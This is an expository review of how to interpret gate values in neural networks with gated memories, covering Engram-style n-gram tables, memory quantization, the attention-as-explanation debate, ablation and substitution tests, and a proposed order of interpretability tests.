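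Researchers can instead place the edges so that every bin holds the same number of tokens. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that such bins generally give less biased estimates of a classifier's calibration, and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which assesses features extracted from a network's activations, divides each feature's inputs into low, medium and high groups according to that feature's own range. The same approach would let researchers compare gates from different layers or models whose typical values differ.

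Even with equal counts, results can depend on where the bin edges fall. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins. For the same Llama 4 Maverick answers, the gap was 0.115 with equal-width bins and 0.078 with equal-count bins. For GPT-5.2, going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins raised the gap from 0.082 to 0.102. The models gave mostly round numbers, and the three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of responses, so moving an edge slightly could move a large share of the answers into another bin. Gates that cluster near 0, 1 or their starting value would cause the same problem. Repeating the analysis with several sets of bins is an easy way to check for it.

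Large token counts can make these averages look more certain than they are. Tokens in one passage share a topic and a style, so each adds less information than an independent token would. Lin's five bins hold 819,200 tokens in all, which equals 800 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If $m$ tokens in each sequence have losses with an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tokens are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

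independent ones. With an assumed $\rho$ of just 0.01, the 819,200 tokens are worth about 73,000, and the margin of error for an overall average is 3.4 times as wide as a simple calculation would suggest. A gap of 1.38 would easily survive that, but many published differences are much smaller.

Resampling whole passages deals with this problem. The researcher draws passages at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Du and colleagues resampled whole responses 2,000 times, and *From Lookups to Lessons* resampled whole questions to calculate its interval for the gate's effect.

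For claims about what gates learn, each training run counts as one observation, because all the tokens in a bin pass through the same trained network. More text makes the averages for that network more precise but can't show whether another network would behave the same way. Lin found that the top bin also had the highest loss in an Engram-Nine model, where frequent sequences made up 69 percent of that bin. This result is better evidence that the pattern is general than another million tokens from the first model would be.

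## Does a larger gate mean that a lookup matters more?

Sorting tokens by gate value shows where a model predicts well or badly, but not which lookups those predictions depend on. Chen and colleagues studied that dependence in October 2026 because they wanted to shrink the memory tables of large models by storing the numbers less precisely. To do that, they had to find out which lookups can tolerate errors.

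The two models studied were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The DeepSeek model has memory modules at layers 2 and 15. At every token, each module reads 24 rows: eight for the last two tokens, eight for the last three and eight for the last four. The Qwen model has one module, at layer 2, which reads 16 rows per token. It also looks up short token sequences, and according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), it uses the same kind of context-dependent gate as Engram.

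Both models depend heavily on these tables. When Chen and colleagues set every row to zero, accuracy on PopQA, a test of facts about mostly obscure people and works, fell from 52.4 to 15.6 percent for the DeepSeek model and from 39.6 to 26.7 percent for the Qwen model. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed the same tables in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* and tested the models on 5,000 of the questions with a different procedure. Accuracy fell from 44.2 to 20.9 percent for DeepSeek and from 36.3 to 26.6 percent for Qwen.

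### The importance formula

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, which replaces each row with a rounded copy. The rounding could do harm through the key, which affects the gate, or through the value. Chen and colleagues tested the two separately in the DeepSeek model. With about one bit per number, accuracy on PopQA fell by 3.87 points. It fell by 4.03 points when only the values were rounded, but rounding only what goes into the gates did no measurable harm (accuracy rose by 0.08). The gates barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.989 between the rounded and original versions.

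Nearly all the damage therefore comes from errors in the value, and the gate scales those errors just as it scales the value itself. From this, Chen and colleagues derived the importance of a single lookup:

$$I_{t,j} = G_t\,\tau_j\,\lVert e_{t,j}\rVert^2, \qquad G_t = \sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\alpha_t^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Here $e_{t,j}$ is the row that hash head $j$ (one hash function with its own table) reads at token $t$. The gate energy $G_t$ is the sum of the squares of the module's four gates at that token. The gain $\tau_j$ measures how strongly the network amplifies rows from that head. A lookup's importance times the relative error in its row is the expected squared size of the error that reaches the hidden state.

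The gate is only one of three factors in a lookup's importance, and a module applies the same gate to all 24 rows it reads at a token. Suppose the gate energy is 0.04. A two-token row with a squared length of 2 and a gain of 2.87, the average for such rows at layer 2, has an importance of 0.23. A four-token row with a squared length of 1 and the average gain of 1.25 has an importance of 0.05, so the first lookup matters more than four times as much with the same gate.

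Using the product also means that the importance stays the same if a network makes its gates larger and its memory vectors proportionally shorter. But the formula describes only the disturbance where the memory enters the network, and ignores what later layers do with it. It also assumes that errors in different rows are unrelated and point in no particular direction.

### A question about a little-known novel

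One PopQA question is "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The DeepSeek model correctly answers Anthony Burgess with its original tables, but answers Ellen Gilchrist with the one-bit tables.

At "The", the last two tokens are "of The", which the memory treats the same as "of the". The rows for this pair came up about half a million times in Chen and colleagues' count of 115 million tokens, and the gate at "The" is 0.035. The model splits "Pianoplayers" into three tokens, whose two-token rows came up at most 15 times. Their gates are 0.203, 0.246 and 0.257, and no other token in the question has a gate above 0.116. Because the square of 0.257 is 54 times the square of 0.035, an equal relative error in rows of the same length and gain would affect the hidden state 54 times as much at the end of the title as at "The".

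Chen and colleagues' example illustrates the formula more than it tests it. They show the gates of only one of the four branches, and they picked a question that the model got wrong because of the rounding.

The example also shows why a large gate doesn't mean the answer is right. At layer 2, nothing from the memory has reached the hidden state yet, so rounding can change the gate only through the key. On English text, the layer-2 gates from the two versions of the table correlate at 0.9998, so the gates on the title were almost certainly about as high when the model's answer was Gilchrist as when it was Burgess.

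The facts depend on what the rows contain. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrote facts by changing only the rows of such a memory. Their edits succeeded on 99.5 percent of the prompts in CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. The researchers did not report how large the gates were on the false answers.

### Frequent rows have smaller gates

The pattern in the Pianoplayers question holds across 4,000 PopQA questions. For two-token rows at layer 2, the gate tends to be larger when the row came up less often in the count (rank correlation −0.40). The next table groups the lookups of these rows by row frequency.

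| Times the row came up in the count | Share of lookups | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.2% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 31.8% | 3.8% |

On average, a lookup of a row that never came up has about 13 times the importance of a lookup in the bottom group. Gates explain only part of this difference. Weighting by gate energy alone reduces the most frequent rows' share of the total from 31.8 percent to 10.9 percent. These rows are also shorter, which reduces their share further to 3.8 percent, so gate and length each reduce it by a factor of about three.

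The table shows that frequent rows have smaller gates and lengths. Because importance includes the gate by definition, the table can't prove that these rows matter less to the model's answers.

The correlation is negative in every case that Chen and colleagues measured, but it ranges from −0.63 for two-token rows on computer code to −0.02 for four-token rows on Chinese text. The correlation for Chinese may look weaker than it is because the counts come from mostly English text. Chen and colleagues describe the relationship as holding in both models, but they give these correlations only for DeepSeek, not for Qwen.

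A row also has no fixed importance. The 57-fold difference in gate energy between two uses of "a good" at layer 15 is between the lowest and highest of 288 lookups of one row. The median gate energy is 0.0107, and the 90th percentile is 4.4 times the 10th. That ratio is typical of layer 15, where its median is 4.3 across rows with at least 20 lookups in a set of English exam passages. At layer 2 the median ratio is only 2.0, perhaps because the hidden state there contains less context for the gate to respond to.

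### Spending precision where the gate is high

To test the formula on actual answers, Chen and colleagues built a storage system called GateRQ. It stores each row as a rough one-bit version plus corrections. In the DeepSeek tables, the rough version alone has a relative error of 27 percent, and one correction reduces this to 7 percent. GateRQ reads the rough version for every lookup, which is enough to compute the gate accurately. It then reads corrections only for the lookups it ranks highest.

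They compared four ways of choosing those lookups. The first ranks them by the importance formula with the current gate. The second uses the same formula with an expected gate, which is an average taken from other text. The third picks the most frequent rows, a common rule for compressing tables in recommendation systems, and the fourth picks at random. In the results below, each rule gives one correction to about 40 percent of lookups.

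| Lookups that get a correction | DeepSeek, PopQA | Qwen, PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 37.1% |
| Most frequent rows | 49.5% | 37.2% |
| Random | 49.8% | 37.9% |
| Highest importance, expected gate | 50.2% | 38.3% |
| Highest importance, current gate | 51.4% | 38.7% |
| All | 51.5% | 38.9% |

In the DeepSeek model, choosing which lookups to correct by their current gate recovered 96 percent of the accuracy that correcting every lookup would recover. Choosing by expected gate recovered 58 percent, choosing at random 41 percent, and choosing by frequency 34 percent. Frequency did worse than random choice because it used the corrections on rows whose errors the gate was already suppressing.

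Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rounding methods and a larger budget. That makes 12 settings and 36 comparisons between the current gate and a rival rule. On PopQA, the current gate did better than the rival in all 36, by 0.39 to 2.86 points, and none of the 95 percent intervals included zero. The 36 results are not independent, since they share two models and one set of questions, and each configuration ran only once. The researchers' predictions are more persuasive, because they wrote them down before the runs. They had fitted the conversion from error to accuracy on earlier runs, but the formula then put the four rules in the right order in all 12 settings.

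The comparison with the expected gate is the most informative one here. Both rules also use row length and gain, so the difference between them must come from the gate. However, the expected gate was an average over rows of similar frequency in the same head, and a more detailed average might do better. Chen and colleagues did not try ranking by the gate alone, which would show how much a reader loses by looking only at gate values.

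On other tests the advantage was smaller. The current gate was significantly better in 20 of 36 comparisons on TriviaQA, 21 on a set of Chinese exam questions and only one on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. In one comparison on TriviaQA, frequency did better by 0.35 points. There was often little for any rule to recover. On TriviaQA, for example, the DeepSeek model scored 82.9 percent with the roughest tables and 82.8 percent with the originals.

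Han and colleagues provide a partial outside check. They compressed the tables of the same two models and a third, and found that varying the number of bits per row by frequency did not help consistently across types of text. They also examined PopQA questions that the Qwen model had answered correctly before compression. New errors were more likely for less popular subjects, but they found no clear link with how often the rarest row in the subject's name came up. An obscure subject can have a name made of common words, so a subject's popularity is a poor substitute for the frequency of its rows.

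This is good evidence that the gate, together with row length and gain, helps to rank where errors in the memory's content do damage. That is narrower than showing how much the model relies on each lookup, because a ranking that works for small errors may not identify the lookups whose removal would change an answer. A relative error of 27 percent in every row lowered the DeepSeek model's PopQA score by 3.9 points. If the damage were proportional, an error of 100 percent would lower it by about 14 points, but removing the tables lowered it by 36.8. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the gates with the model's output probabilities, so their results don't show whether the model is more confident in its answer where the gates are high.

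The near-zero gates in *Think Twice* did match how little the memory mattered. Deleting the memory from the larger finished Metis model changed the loss by less than 0.001.

### Why did a small model show the opposite?

In Lin's small Engram models, gates were higher on frequent sequences. Chen and colleagues mention the conflict in an appendix but do not investigate it. They note that Lin's model was trained on only 82 million tokens.

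The type of test text probably isn't the explanation. Lin used English educational web pages. On ordinary English documents, the correlation between gate and frequency is −0.51 for the DeepSeek model's two-token rows at layer 2, which is stronger than on PopQA.

Depth doesn't explain it either. Lin's gates favoured frequent sequences most reliably at layer 2, and some favoured rare ones at layer 6. If depth were the cause, the DeepSeek model's gates should favour rare sequences weakly or not at all at layer 2, and more strongly at layer 15. On English text, they favour rare sequences slightly more at layer 2. Depth may still have an effect within a small model, where layer 2 is a sixth of the way through the network.

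Training length is more plausible, because the preference in Lin's models was still shrinking when training stopped. A sequence that occurs once in 100 million tokens would come up about once in Lin's training run, so its row would be nearly untrained. In a run of 805 billion tokens, it would come up about 8,000 times, and its row could be well trained. It makes sense for a gate to stay low on a nearly untrained row, which contains mostly noise.

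Long training alone is not enough, though, since the Metis gates closed almost completely over 805 billion tokens. Table size may be part of the reason. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports about 16 million rows per table, roughly nine times as many as the Metis tables had, so a rare sequence in the Metis models may more often have used a row that common sequences had shaped. *Think Twice* does not compare gates on frequent and rare sequences, so it can't show whether the Metis gates opened more for one kind than the other before they closed.

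Scale could also affect how much the main network needs the memory. A large, well-trained network can predict what follows common phrases without help, so a memory helps most with rare names. Lin's small, briefly trained network may have needed help with common phrases too. A gate that opens where the memory reduces the loss would then open more for frequent sequences in the small model and for rare ones in the large model.

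*Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training* (2026) adds a memory for technical text to a network that has already been trained. In its heatmap, gates are high on a product name, an error code and the names of interfaces, but not unusually high on the ordinary digits 2 and 3. This fits the idea that a capable network uses the memory for what it doesn't already know. But the heatmap shows a few chosen examples without frequency counts. Product names that are rare in general text may have been common in the technical text used to train the memory. If so, the heatmap would agree with Lin's result.

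The models also differ in other ways. Lin's three memory layers share one set of tables, while the DeepSeek model has separate tables for each module that were trained differently, and no convolution after the gate. The measurements differ too, since Lin only split sequences into frequent and rare, while Chen and colleagues ranked rows by their counts.

No published study appears to separate these explanations. To do so, researchers would need to train one design with several table sizes and main networks, and measure the correlation between gate and frequency at intervals during training. If training length is the main cause, the correlation should start positive and turn negative within a single run.

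## What happens when gates or memories are altered on purpose?

Chen and colleagues altered a memory mildly by rounding its rows. Researchers can also force gates to other values, delete the inputs with the largest gates, or replace what a memory returns. These experiments test different claims, so a result that settles one may not settle another. Many of the ideas about how to interpret them come from a 2019 dispute over attention weights.

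### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) altered the attention weights in trained recurrent networks and left everything else unchanged. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, different weights should lead to different predictions. For one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste". When another set of weights emphasised "was" instead, the prediction stayed at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights among the review's words changed the output by a median of 0.006.

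In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, and it is easy to find weights that give the same output when over a hundred of them can be adjusted separately for each review. They also trained networks with equal weights on every word. On a news-sorting task, these networks scored 0.960 out of 1, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so altering the weights there could reveal little.

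They then passed the learned weights to a simpler network that reads each word separately. In detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending to other words, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train such alternative models for question answering and for inference between sentences, so the original finding may not extend far beyond simple classification.

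Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Highlighting the word "waste" in a negative review is a plausible explanation of why a model classified the review as negative, but to find out whether it is faithful, someone has to change the model or its input and see how the output changes.

### Overriding, shuffling and swapping gates

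Wilber and colleagues raised one copy switch by hand in a handful of summaries. Niu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture—Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, altered gates more systematically, in networks that solve the differential equations of physics. Such a network takes a position, and often a time, and outputs a quantity such as the height of a wave. In this design, each of four layers has two encoders that turn the position and time into two sets of 50 numbers. Mixing weights combine the sets number by number, which makes 200 pairs of weights for every point. In finished networks for three equations, the researchers changed these weights in four ways:

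| Change | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Set every weight to 0.5 | The total of 1 | Every learned preference |
| Set each weight to its average over all points | Each weight's typical value | Its variation from point to point |
| Shuffle the weights between points | The full range of values | The match between a value and its point |
| Swap the two weights in each pair | How uneven each pair is | Which encoder gets more |

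Every change raised the error in all five training runs for all three equations, by roughly 100 to 1,000 times for the Burgers equation and 10 to 100 times for the other two. Shuffling is especially informative because the network still receives gate values of the usual sizes, but at the wrong points. Swapping the two values in a pair, such as 0.9 and 0.1, made the predictions far worse without changing the gate entropy, which shows how little entropy can reveal.

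Most of the damage from overriding the gates occurred because the rest of the network had adapted to them, so these increases overstate how much the gates contribute to accuracy. Niu and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with every weight fixed at 0.5, or with learned weights that stay the same at every point. These networks' errors were only 1.3 to 4.3 times that of the full design. Even this gap may overstate the value of the gates, because the simpler networks had about a sixth as many parameters.

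Shuffling had almost no effect on the film review and a very large effect here. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. The typical error for the Burgers equation was about 0.07 percent of the size of the solution, so a hundredfold increase brings it to 7 percent. If a network only had to classify a quantity as positive or negative, the same shuffling might barely change its accuracy.

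Niu and colleagues' experiment also changed all the gates at once, so it shows that the network depends on the pattern of its gates, but not that an encoder with a weight of 0.9 at a given point matters more there than one with a weight of 0.1. Both encoders receive the same coordinates, so neither is an external memory.

Overriding a gate that never changes can also show whether it does anything. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, built a system with a gate for each time segment and each electrode to diagnose illness from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. During training, a penalty discourages the gates from changing when the recording changes slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that a gate with the same value for every recording incurs no penalty, so a gate can be stable without selecting anything.

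In the version that detects cerebrovascular disease, the time gates averaged 0.998 and hardly varied. Wang and colleagues set all the time gates to the same value and tested eight values between 0 and 0.999. Closing the gates completely lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy people, by 7.3 percentage points. In the version that detects depression, lowering the gates from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced it by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a nearly constant gate can be either unimportant or necessary for every input, and that overriding its value shows which it is.

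The method is sound, but the figures are hard to interpret. In the paper's main results, the system scored 58.0 percent on cerebrovascular disease and 58.8 percent on depression, where guessing would score 50. If the override test started from similar scores, the 7.3-point loss on cerebrovascular disease removed nearly all of the system's advantage over guessing, so the gate mattered. The 44.1-point loss on depression would leave a score of about 15 percent, far worse than guessing, which suggests that this test started from a much higher score. But Wang and colleagues state that both measurements used the same test recordings, so the figures are inconsistent. Reporting the loss as a share of the score above chance would have revealed the inconsistency.

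### Removing inputs and components in order of weight

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the inputs with the largest gates matter most. They ranked the segments or electrodes by gate value, replaced them with zeros from the highest rank down, 10 percent at a time, and recorded the probability of the target diagnosis. They then started from an empty recording and restored the inputs in the same order. If the ranking is useful, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during restoration. The gap is the average probability during restoration minus the average during deletion, so averages of 0.70 and 0.54, for example, give a gap of 0.16.

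A random order gives a gap of about zero, because restoring a random 30 percent of the inputs leaves the same kind of recording as deleting a random 70 percent.

| Task | Gap for time segments | Gap for electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recordings | 0.161 | 0.061 |
| Type of event | 0.150 | −0.003 |
| Seizures | 0.098 | −0.010 |
| Stage of cognitive decline | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Depression | 0.148 | 0.104 |
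| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.196 | −0.04 |

The time gates ranked segments usefully on every task, but the electrode gates ranked electrodes in a clearly useful way on only two. On the cognitive decline task, the electrodes with the largest gates mattered less than those with the smallest. So whether a gate's size is a good guide to importance can depend on the task, even for the same kind of gate in the same design.

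Even a positive gap can be hard to interpret. The time gates for cerebrovascular disease had almost identical values, so tiny differences determined their ranking, yet the gap was 0.196. If those differences mostly depended on a segment's position in the recording, the gap could reflect which part of a recording is generally most informative. Deleting segments from first to last, and separately from last to first, would test this.

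After the gates, the system forms one estimate from the time segments and another from the electrodes. It combines them using mixing weights based on the variance the network assigns to each, with the remaining weight on a fixed default. A higher weight therefore means greater certainty by the network's own measure. However, the more certain estimate was not always the one whose removal did more damage. The electrode estimate got the larger weight on all six tasks, but removing it did more damage than removing the time estimate on only three. On the other three, it did slightly less, by at most 1.9 points.

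*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) applies a similar test to a detector of fake voices. The detector combines WavLM, a large pretrained speech network, with hand-designed acoustic measurements, which use attention to read from 13 of WavLM's layers. The average attention weights were stable across random resamples of the test recordings (rank correlation 0.99). Won then removed the layers from this attention path one at a time. For replayed recordings of real speech, removing a layer that received more attention tended to raise the error more (correlation 0.62). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers.

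Removing the hand-designed measurements raised the error rate on replayed speech from 2.00 to 2.76 percent but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19 to 1.52 percent. Won criticises an earlier study for treating gate weights in a similar detector as a contribution of roughly 20 percent. A source with a weight of that size could improve the predictions or make them worse. Won's results come from a single trained model, so they show that stable weights can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens.

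### Removing an input and retraining

Training a new network without an input avoids the unfamiliar state that ablation creates, and many researchers treat the result as the best measure of that input's importance. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) compared this measure with gate values in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. They simulated EEG signals using a model of brain activity with four adjustable parameters, then trained networks to infer those parameters from seven measurements of each signal. A small gating network received all seven measurements and produced a gate for each. One version used sigmoid gates and another used softmax gates.

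The researchers computed a gate-based score for each measurement by multiplying its gate by its absolute standardised value and averaging over many signals. For comparison, they retrained the system without each measurement in turn and recorded the drop in $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true parameters that the estimates explain. They repeated everything with nine random seeds.

| Measurement | Drop in $R^2$ without it | Sigmoid score | Softmax score |
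|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

Removing total signal power hurt the model by far the most, yet this measurement had the lowest sigmoid score and the second-lowest softmax score. The average rank correlation between a measurement's gate score and the harm from removing it was −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates, and it was negative for all nine seeds. The network with sigmoid gates was as accurate as one without gates ($R^2$ of 0.792 and 0.791), so damage to the model from the gates does not explain the mismatch.

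However, part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers calculated the score. With the gates alone, the correlations weaken to −0.30 and −0.21. Standardising gives every measurement the same standard deviation, but a measurement with a few extreme values still has a lower average size. Signal power and kurtosis often have extreme values, which may help explain their low scores.

There are also only seven measurements, so a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result is repeatable across the nine seeds for these measurements and this simulator, but the seeds add no new measurements. Without signal power, both correlations are −0.41.

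A more basic difficulty is that retraining measures whether an input is replaceable. Suppose a network predicts ice-cream sales by averaging two thermometers that always agree. Retraining it without one of them changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero. But the original trained network relies on both, and its predictions go badly wrong if one breaks.

Something similar may have happened here. Hjorth mobility and dominant frequency, which had the highest sigmoid scores, both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so a retrained network can largely replace one with the other. The gated network could therefore rely heavily on both even though neither is essential by itself. Signal power is the only one of the seven that measures the signal's strength. As usually defined, the others don't change when the whole signal is doubled.

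The retrained networks may not match the gated ones. For each seed, Deshmukh and colleagues trained three networks with all the measurements (ungated, sigmoid and softmax) and seven with one measurement missing, so they had only those seven to compare with both gated designs.

Information can also get through a low gate. The score for signal power was still 58 percent of the highest sigmoid score, and later layers can amplify a weak signal. Because the gating network receives all seven measurements, the gates on the other six could also carry information about signal power.

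Deshmukh and colleagues call the gate "plausible but not faithful", partly because its rankings were consistent across seeds. As with Won's attention weights, consistency isn't evidence that the gate is faithful. The Deshmukh experiment is good evidence against using gates to decide which measurements a scientist could leave out, but it doesn't show whether the gates ranked measurements by how much the gated network used them. One could test this by taking the trained gated network and replacing one measurement at a time with its average value.

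### Replacing what the memory returns

None of these experiments can show whether a model needs the right content from its memory or just something that resembles a memory. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested this by replacing the retrieved content at the moment the model reads it. The rest of the computation up to that point stays the same. They measure how much of the memory's benefit survives:

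$$\text{benefit recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{substitute}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the model's score with a substitute, with no memory content, or with the correct memory. A recovery of 1 means the substitute works as well as the correct memory, and 0 means it does not help. The memory's specificity relative to that substitute is 1 minus the recovery.

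Their main model, DINO-WM, predicts a video's next frames using vectors that represent each frame. The researchers attached a memory that stores the vectors of earlier frames by camera position and adds what it retrieves through a learned gate. When the camera returned to a place, they measured the distance between the predicted vector and the one from the earlier visit. The next table covers 100 such returns in Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people doing activities such as cooking, dancing and playing sports.

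| Content supplied | Gate | Size of the addition | Error | Benefit recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 1.000 | 328.5 | 0.444 | 100% |
| Memory of another scene | 1.000 | 329.5 | 0.447 | 99% |
| Average of all training memories | 1.000 | 328.7 | 0.433 | 103% |
| One fixed vector, learned for the purpose | 1.000 | 79.6 | 0.699 | 36% |
| Random vector | 0.586 | 13.8 | 0.843 | 0% |
| Zeros | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0% |

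For the memory of another scene, the recovery is (0.845 − 0.447) / (0.845 − 0.444) = 0.398 / 0.401, or 99 percent. The formula also works for errors because both differences change sign. In the main test, with 933 returns, correct memories lowered the error from 0.851 to 0.456. A memory of another scene recovered 93 percent of that benefit, and an average memory recovered all of it.

The researchers made each substitution before the gate, so the gate could have closed when the content was wrong. It stayed fully open for correct, wrong and generic memories, and for a fixed vector that recovered only about a third of the benefit. If training supplied only genuine retrievals, the gate would not have been trained to reject anything else. The model did rely on its memory, since its error nearly doubled without it, but it would be wrong to conclude from a gate of 1.000 that the model was recalling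 an earlier visit.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the memory mainly repairs the model's internal representation by moving it toward the kind of vector that memories usually contain. To test this, they gradually moved an average memory away from the memories seen in training. Recovery fell from 102 percent to 1 percent, and was already down to 32 percent while the gate was still at 1.000. Recovery also fell sharply when they changed only the vector's direction and kept its size, so the size of the added vector cannot explain the benefit.

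The error measure may contribute to the result. If most frames in a collection have similar vectors, moving any prediction toward the average will reduce its distance from the target. The right memory might matter more if the model had to pick one place from several. Look-alike scenes probably don't explain the result, since the difference between right and wrong memories was about as small for visually distinctive activities as for generic ones.

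Other datasets and models gave different results. On 7-Scenes, a set of indoor videos, an average memory recovered 101 percent of the benefit. On another set, TUM, it recovered 70 percent, but the margin of error was wide because the test used only two recordings. WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video, depends on the memory's broader context. A memory of the wrong place from the same journey recovered 94.1 percent, while one from a different journey and landscape recovered 43.7 percent. The WorldMem percentages use zeros as the baseline because the researchers could not switch its memory off.

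SAM 2, which follows an object through a video and marks its outline, works well only with the right memory. In ten videos, its average score was 0.926 with the correct memory of the object's position and shape, 0.182 with a memory of another object, and 0.173 with zeros in place of the memory. The wrong memory gave about 1 percent of the correct memory's gain over zeros. When an object had disappeared and come back, the score at its return fell from 0.459 with the correct memory to 0.000 with the wrong one, below the 0.036 with zeros. The same test can therefore detect strong dependence on what the memory contains.

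SAM 2 has a second memory, a compact description of the object called a pointer. Replacing the pointer made almost no difference while the object was visible (0.927 compared with 0.926), but the score fell from 0.459 to 0.385 when the object returned after an absence. A memory can be useful only on hard inputs, so an average over easy and hard inputs would hide when the model relies on it.

Cai and colleagues successfully edited an Engram-style table, which is similar evidence that a language model's answers can depend on what the table's rows contain.

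### An order of tests for a trained model

Someone with a trained model that has a gated memory can start with tests that only record numbers while it runs, then move on to tests that change the model. The next table lists the easiest tests first and the most decisive one last.

| Test | Reading it can refute | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the gate, the output probability and whether each answer is right | A high gate means that the answer is probably right | Among answers with the same output probability, those with high gates are right no more often |
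| Compare the entropies of the two distributions, if the gate mixes distributions | A high gate means that the memory is more certain than the main network | The gate is no higher where the memory's distribution is the more concentrated one |
| Measure the size of what the memory adds, relative to the hidden state | A high gate means a large contribution | The addition is tiny, or no larger where the gate is high |
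| Hold the gate at its average, then shuffle it among similar tokens | The gate's changes from token to token matter | The loss stays the same |
| Close the gate at one token at a time | The model relies on the memory more where the gate is higher | Closing high gates does no more damage than closing low ones |
| Replace the retrieved content and keep the original gate | The model uses the particular content it retrieved | A wrong entry keeps nearly all of the benefit |

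The first three tests need only one run through the text. Like any comparison of tokens, they must control for frequency, position and type of text. The first test refutes the idea that the gate adds information about correctness, even if high gates and correct answers tend to occur together. If the gate mixes two distributions, the memory's responsibility for the chosen word replaces the size of its addition.

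Shuffling requires one more run for each version. An unchanged loss is strong evidence against this interpretation of the weights, but a higher loss is only weak evidence for it, as Niu and colleagues found with retrained networks.

Closing gates one token at a time is slower because each token needs its own run, but a few hundred tokens spread across the range of gate values may be enough. Switching off the whole memory, as Cheng and colleagues did with Engram, can't replace this test. The tokens should be about equally difficult to predict without the memory. If a token has several gates, the researcher should close all of them and record the loss on later words too.

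The final test should use more than one substitute for the right entry. If an entry about a related subject works almost as well as the right one but an unrelated entry does not, the model uses the general context, as WorldMem does. If an average of many entries is enough, the benefit doesn't depend on what the memory retrieved.

Retraining without the memory costs far more than any of these tests and shows only whether the memory was replaceable.

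The strongest evidence that a model relies on an entry comes from replacing it with one that gives a different, specific answer. Suppose a researcher changes the entry for Australia's capital from "Canberra" to "Sydney" and keeps the gate at its original value. If the model then answers "Sydney" and its answers about other countries stay the same, its original answer, "Canberra", came from that entry.
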